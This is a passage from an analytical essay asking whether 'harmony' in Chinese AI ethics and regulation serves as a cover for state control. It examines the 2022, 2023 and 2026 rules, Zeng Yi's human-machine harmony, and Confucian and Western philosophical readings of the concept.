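Those April 2026 rules are among several sets that bind companies offering AI services to the Chinese public. One set, on "deep synthesis", governs the labelling of AI-generated images and video and, according to Ryan and colleagues, requires providers to restrict content that disrupts the social order. The sets on recommendation algorithms, generative AI and human-like services impose similar duties. The algorithm rules took effect in March 2022 and cover the systems that rank posts, search results and videos. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) gives the Chinese text and a translation. Article 1 lists promoting core socialist values among the rules' aims. Article 6 requires companies to uphold "mainstream value orientations", spread "positive energy" (the Party's term for uplifting content)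 and avoid upsetting the social order. Article 11 requires them to include material that fits mainstream values on front pages and in lists of trending searches.

The rules require closer supervision of services that could influence public opinion. A service with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization" must register its algorithm within ten working days and undergo a security assessment. Article 14 also forbids companies from influencing public opinion by manipulating rankings or hiding information. This protects users from the platforms but does not restrict the state's own guidance of opinion.

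The generative AI measures followed in August 2023. Article 4, in the translation AGORA reproduces (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023), obliges everyone who provides or uses such services to uphold core socialist values, and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines "national unity and social stability". Article 17 applies the public-opinion test from the 2022 provisions to chatbots and image generators. Seven government bodies issued the measures. One was the science ministry, whose expert committee had put harmony first among its principles four years earlier, but the Chinese text of the measures does not contain the word hexie.

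The 2026 measures cover services that simulate a person's character and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and four other government bodies issued them on 10 April, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and they took effect on 15 July. In a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, article 8 bans content that violates core socialist values, incites subversion or spreads rumours. Article 11 requires training data to conform to the same values. If the authorities find a serious breach that no other law covers, they can stop the service and fine the provider up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if the breach has harmed someone's life or health.

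| Rules | Main terms for the duty to control content | Role of public opinion | Hexie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms (2022) | Mainstream values, positive energy, social order; core socialist values as an aim | Decides who must register and undergo assessment | Absent |
| Generative AI (2023) | Core socialist values, national security, social stability | Same | Absent |
| Human-like services (2026) | Core socialist values, national security | Not mentioned | No equivalent in the Japanese translation |

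The absence of "harmony" from the third set is the most surprising, because these measures are about how people get on with machines, which is what human-machine harmony is supposed to mean. They cover dependence, manipulation and loneliness. An earlier draft came a little closer to the philosophical tradition. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, it required training data to "reflect excellent traditional Chinese culture" as well as core socialist values. The final version kept only the requirement about socialist values.

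Harmony does enter all three sets indirectly, because it is one of the core socialist values. The Party's official guidance, in DigiChina's *Opinions Concerning Fostering and Practicing the Socialist Core Value View*, groups it with prosperity, democracy and civility as a goal for the nation. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Core Socialist Values* traces the list to 2006, under Hu Jintao, and explains it partly as an attempt to make citizens resistant to liberal ideology. A regulator who wanted to punish a company for disharmonious content could therefore claim a legal basis.

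But freedom, equality and the rule of law are on the same list and are included in the rules in the same way. If a reference to the list were enough to make harmony a justification for censorship, it would make freedom one too. The rules explicitly require companies to suppress content involving subversion, separatism and damage to the country's image. The risk categories that Colville and colleagues reproduce from the official test questions are similar and do not include harmony.

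### If control rests on other words

If "harmony" were deleted from every Chinese AI ethics document, companies would still have to screen their training data and register their algorithms, and the reasons for Qwen to refuse a picture of Tiananmen would be the same. The 2026 ethics review measures do name harmony among their aims, but they create no penalties of their own.

This makes it less likely that "harmony" is a deliberate euphemism for control, at least within China. Regulators have little reason to disguise an aim that they state in published rules, which say that AI must not undermine social stability. The vagueness of "harmony" also matters less, because "social stability" and "mainstream values" are just as open to interpretation and regulators can enforce them. A European negotiator who obtained a precise definition of "harmony" would not have narrowed those terms.

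Two documents for readers abroad give little support to the idea that "harmony" is a cover meant for foreigners, a gentle word in the ethics documents while the law uses harder ones. Officials do sometimes soften AI documents for foreign readers. Colville and colleagues compared the Chinese and English versions of the internet regulator's 2025 AI safety framework. The Chinese version warns that illegal content from AI models threatens "social stability, public safety, and ideological security", but the English version omits ideological security. Officials removed a revealing phrase there, but did not replace it with harmony. The foreign ministry also left human-machine harmony out of its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which was written for an international audience and would have been an obvious place for it.

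A government justifies itself through more than the wording of its rules. Years of slogans about a harmonious society may have made people more willing to accept censorship in the name of stability, even where no regulation mentions harmony. Testing this would require speeches, court judgments or surveys in which officials or citizens connect harmony to the control of AI. ASPI's image tests and the China Media Project's questions to chatbots were not designed to find such a connection.

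## What do those who take harmony as a real ethical ideal reply?

### Harmony between people and machines

Zeng Yi wrote his Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles in 2018, a year before the Beijing AI Principles and the Governance Principles, according to *Ethical Principles, Norms and Specifications*, a list on his research institute's website. The list also names him as a main author of the Governance Principles, which strengthens the case that the word "harmony" came from him.

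In an essay for Nesta, the technology adviser Danit Gal reports Zeng's explanation of "optimising symbiosis", a phrase in the Beijing principles. Zeng says it refers to harmony in Chinese philosophy, where all forms of life evolve together instead of competing, and he thinks it applies especially to people and machines. In an interview quoted in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (Zhu, 2022), he calls human-centred AI principles short-sighted. He says they describe people's relations with nature poorly and would fit badly if AI systems became conscious or became moral agents. *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), from his institute, starts from the expectation that humans will probably lose their place at the top of the "intelligence pyramid".

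Zeng wants to prevent conflict between humans and powerful machines, not public unrest. But he says in the interview that in a society shared with AI, human beings "also need to transform". That remark comes closer than anything in the official texts to Arcesati's suspicion that human-machine harmony means preparing the public for monitoring.

That interpretation is unlikely in context, since Zeng was talking about machines that might have minds, not about cameras. He has also criticised monitoring. In *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, slides for a talk, Zeng (2020) objected to facial and emotion recognition in classrooms, which he said had emerged in China, America and the EU. He wrote that it had changed how teachers and students deal with each other "in a bad and unreliable way", and imagined a child who grew up under it and took revenge by inventing protection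 from AI surveillance. The slides also mention using AI to prevent bullying, so he doesn't reject all monitoring.

The slides undermine the simplest version of this defence, that harmony in AI ethics is only about machines. Zeng traces the idea to Confucius and lists harmony among "self, family, governments", among races and countries, and between humans and AI. For him, harmony between humans and AI extends an older social and political ideal. A more accurate defence is that his ideal differs from the Party's, and the slides' advice to "Be in Harmony, yet be different!" supports this.

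Critics can rightly answer that an author's intentions do not bind the state that adopts the text. Negotiations at UNESCO show how easily a scholar's term becomes tied to the state's. Zeng sat on the expert group for UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and proposed harmonious symbiosis as a core value. According to Zhu, several Asian and African expert groups and government representatives approved. Others could not accept the terms "harmony" and "a community with a shared future for mankind", another translation of Xi Jinping's "community of common destiny". The text that all 193 member states adopted refers instead to "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies".

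Zhu does not give the objectors' reasons. But a delegate who distrusted Chinese diplomacy had good reason to be wary of both phrases when they appeared side by side. Much of Zeng's idea survived without the word, since the recommendation still says that AI should not threaten the coexistence of humans, other living beings and nature.

His intentions would matter more if they had shaped how anyone builds or regulates AI. Gal reports that Chinese experts were debating how to apply harmony to AI, but that the concept did not yet have a practical role. Officials who wanted to give it another meaning would have had no established practice to overturn.

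### Harmony without sameness

Zeng's advice to be different echoes a saying of Confucius. In Analects 13.23, the junzi, or exemplary person, harmonises (he, 和) without being the same as others (tong, 同), while the petty person does the reverse. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), classical commentators explained this with the example of keng, a millet gruel in which the cook combines whatever ingredients the place and season offer.

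The philosopher Chenyang Li has developed the idea into a full theory. In *Active Harmony, Passive Harmony, Freedom, and Domination* (2020), he gives harmony five features. The parties differ, and their differences create tension. The tension restrains them but also gives them energy to cooperate. Each party changes and grows, and the relationship needs constant renewal. A married couple who argue, adjust and share burdens fairly are in harmony in this sense. A couple who avoid each other have only a minimal, "passive" harmony.

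Li also requires equity, meaning that each party gets its due. This separates harmony from domination, in which one party controls another by force or threat. Domination can look peaceful. In a story from the Zuo Commentary, an ancient chronicle, the duke of Qi boasts of his good relationship with his minister Ju, who always agrees with him. The philosopher Yanzi replies that this is only sameness, like making soup by adding water to water. Li infers that Ju agreed out of fear, although the duke never had to threaten him, and calls this soft domination.

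Li does not discuss AI, but a Chinese company behaves much like Ju when it trains its chatbot to repeat the government's position on Xinjiang because it knows what the regulator expects. By Li's standard the result is not harmony, even if the conversation is calm. Li also cites the slang term "harmonised" and says that oppressive governments force people into submission in the name of social harmony.

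Hine and Floridi apply the same saying to the Party. They draw on the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, who describes harmony as "harmonisation", a process in which people keep balancing competing claims as circumstances change. On this view, silencing one side interrupts the process. Hine and Floridi argue that harmony does not require total agreement, and that the Party could lay the foundation for an inclusive form of harmonisation by tolerating dissent. They also cite the Confucian thinker Mencius, who put the people first and the ruler last, and held that a ruler who endangers the stability of society should lose his position.

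Hine and Floridi's criticism is gentler than it may appear, because they say what the Party could do without quite accusing it of betraying Confucius. They also describe Confucian government as paternal, with the state setting a vision of harmony that others work to follow.

The saying does refute one argument for the social-control reading, that anyone who values harmony must want conformity. It also conflicts with Hine and Floridi's reading of the characters in hexie.

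But it does not refute the reading as a whole, which is about what officials do with the word. An official who deleted a post in the name of harmony would be doing what the critics describe, even if Confucius would have disapproved. Li accepts that such misuse happens and calls confusing domination with harmony the greatest challenge to the ideal today.

The link between harmony and stability also predates the Party. In Analects 16.1, Confucius says that rulers should worry less about poverty than about instability, and he names harmony among the remedies. Li explains the classical word for stability with an old definition, "being fond of harmony and not contentious". An official who values harmony mainly for order is therefore drawing on the tradition, though he leaves out the part about difference.

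Li's theory also needs institutions. It allows hierarchy, provided that ministers can tell the ruler he is wrong and he treats them with respect. In Confucius's time these conditions depended on the ruler's goodwill, and Li concludes that Confucians in a democratic age must seek democratic protection against domination. Li and the Western critics largely agree that people should be able to contradict the government safely, and nothing in the AI principles secures that.

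### Cultural difference and Chinese debate

Some scholars think that Western readers misjudge the Chinese principles by judging them against European expectations. In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne (2021) compared the eight Governance Principles with the seven requirements of the EU's expert group on AI. Both lists cover fairness, privacy and safety, but the European requirements are conditions to meet, such as that AI "must be fair", while the Chinese principles are goals to work toward, such as eliminating prejudice "as much as possible" and continually improving transparency.

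Fung and Etienne explain the difference through history. Europeans learned from the Enlightenment and totalitarianism to protect the individual from the state. The Confucian tradition, in their account, is based on trust in capable and virtuous leaders to govern for the people. The Chinese principles therefore assume that citizens trust the state to protect them from companies, whereas the European ones are meant to earn the trust of a sceptical public. On this view, "harmony" is an instruction to developers to work for the good of society, and only someone who already distrusts the state would read it as a threat.

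This helps explain the soft wording of the Chinese principles, but it supports the social-control reading it is meant to answer. Fung and Etienne describe harmony as a balance that people reach by controlling extreme passions and avoiding conflict, which leaves little room for the tension in Li's account. They compare the state's access to personal data with parents' access to their children's. They also write that a Confucian society does not tolerate disinformation because it promotes discord. Although they are sympathetic to harmony, Fung and Etienne connect it with control of information more directly than Arcesati does, and they never ask who decides what counts as disinformation.

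Their evidence for a Confucian explanation is also weak. They cite surveys in which Chinese respondents express high trust in their government and in AI. But they report that people in Japan, which they call a similar Buddhist and Confucian culture, trust their government less than people in many EU countries do. If Confucian heritage produced political trust, we would expect to find it in Japan too. They also note that the May Fourth Movement of 1919 rejected Confucian values and that the "harmonious society" returned only under recent generations of Chinese leaders, which makes it at least partly a policy.

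Wong, whose idea of harmony Hine and Floridi borrowed, has warned against this kind of appeal to culture. *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* describes two ways malign actors can use culture to evade ethical demands. They can say that the local culture lacks a value, such as privacy, or that it holds a conflicting one, such as a belief that state intervention is good. Fung and Etienne are not malign actors, but a government could use their account in both ways.

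Wong does not treat human rights as a complete answer either. *Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values, and Human Rights*, a later chapter, applies to AI the old complaint that universal rights fail to accommodate local values. That complaint would apply to a European who dismisses harmony because it is not on a list of rights, but it would apply to one who objects to the detention of Uyghurs only if someone could show that Chinese culture, including Uyghur culture, approves of the detention.

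Another way to check a claim about what a culture values is to look at what people in it say. Junhua Zhu, of the University of Turku in Finland, did this for Chinese academics. Zhu searched CNKI, China's main database of scholarly articles, for "AI ethics" in leading social science journals from 2011 to 2020 and found 328 articles, all but three from 2019 and 2020. After removing irrelevant ones, Zhu read the remaining 262 line by line and coded the issues, examples, remedies and guidelines in each, along with the authors' gender and affiliation.

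Privacy was the most common concern, with 99 mentions, followed by equality with 95 and threats to human agency with 88. Zhu points out that this contradicts the claim that people in China do not care about privacy. Zeng's slides report a similar finding from a survey of 1,137 people, who still cared about privacy during the Covid-19 pandemic. The first of Wong's two excuses therefore looks false in this case.

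The scholars did not share a single "Chinese" view of AI either, and treating "harmony" as the key to Chinese thinking about AI misses most of their debate. Some insisted that ethics must remain centred on humans. Others rejected this, among them Song Bing, who argued that Confucianism, Buddhism and Taoism all have roots that are not human-centred. Many wanted binding rules, and the scholars proposed legislation more often (69 times) than ethical principles (52). They also cited the EU's data protection law about twice as often as the Governance Principles.

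But scholars in the debate largely avoided discussing the state. When they gave examples of unethical AI, they named Google 41 times, Facebook 32 times and Microsoft 21 times. They named ByteDance, the most frequently mentioned Chinese company, eight times. They said very little about government facial recognition or social credit, and those who discussed the loss of freedom seldom used the word "freedom".

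Zhu suggests that scholars may be avoiding controversy or journals may be filtering out criticism of domestic cases, but does not settle on either explanation. Zhu also quotes Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, who wrote that neither the public nor the government now much welcomes intellectuals who criticise society's problems. Censors later removed her article.

The review covers only the years before China's rules on generative AI, and a search for "ethics" would miss articles that use "governance" instead. Still, it supports the view that Western critics underrate Chinese debate, while confirming Arcesati's point that the debate has limits. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022), a study published by Tsinghua University, similarly finds that Chinese AI ethics comes from a fairly stable group of officials,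 academics and companies, which government actors cultivate and lead.

### Harmony in research from 2025 and 2026

Few recent English-language papers seem to answer the Western critics directly. The English-language work tends to use or classify the concept of harmony without defending it against the charge of social control. Chinese scholars may have answered the critics in Chinese-language journals, where the debate that Zhu studied took place.

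*Positive Alignment* (2026) draws on Confucian harmony, among other traditions, to argue that AI should help people flourish and not merely satisfy their preferences. Such an AI would consider a user's relationships as well as their wishes, and might help groups deliberate about values they disagree on. This is close to Li's harmony, because the disagreement remains and the AI helps people work through it, which a chatbot could not do if it refused to discuss a protest.

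Other papers still make the older association between harmony and order. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of regulatory systems, says that China's AI ethics emphasises "societal harmony" and puts collective well-being above individual autonomy. Like Arcesati, it treats social stability as one of the aims of Chinese AI ethics, but it presents this as a difference in approach.

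The association can also enter the instructions that researchers give to AI systems. *PICACO* (2025) presents a method for steering a language model towards several values at once through its prompt. It represents Confucianism by matching Confucian virtues to benevolence, conformity, tradition and security, four values from a standard psychological list. It links security to the "harmony and stability of society". A model prompted this way would treat conformity as a Confucian value, although Analects 13.23 warns against mistaking sameness for harmony.
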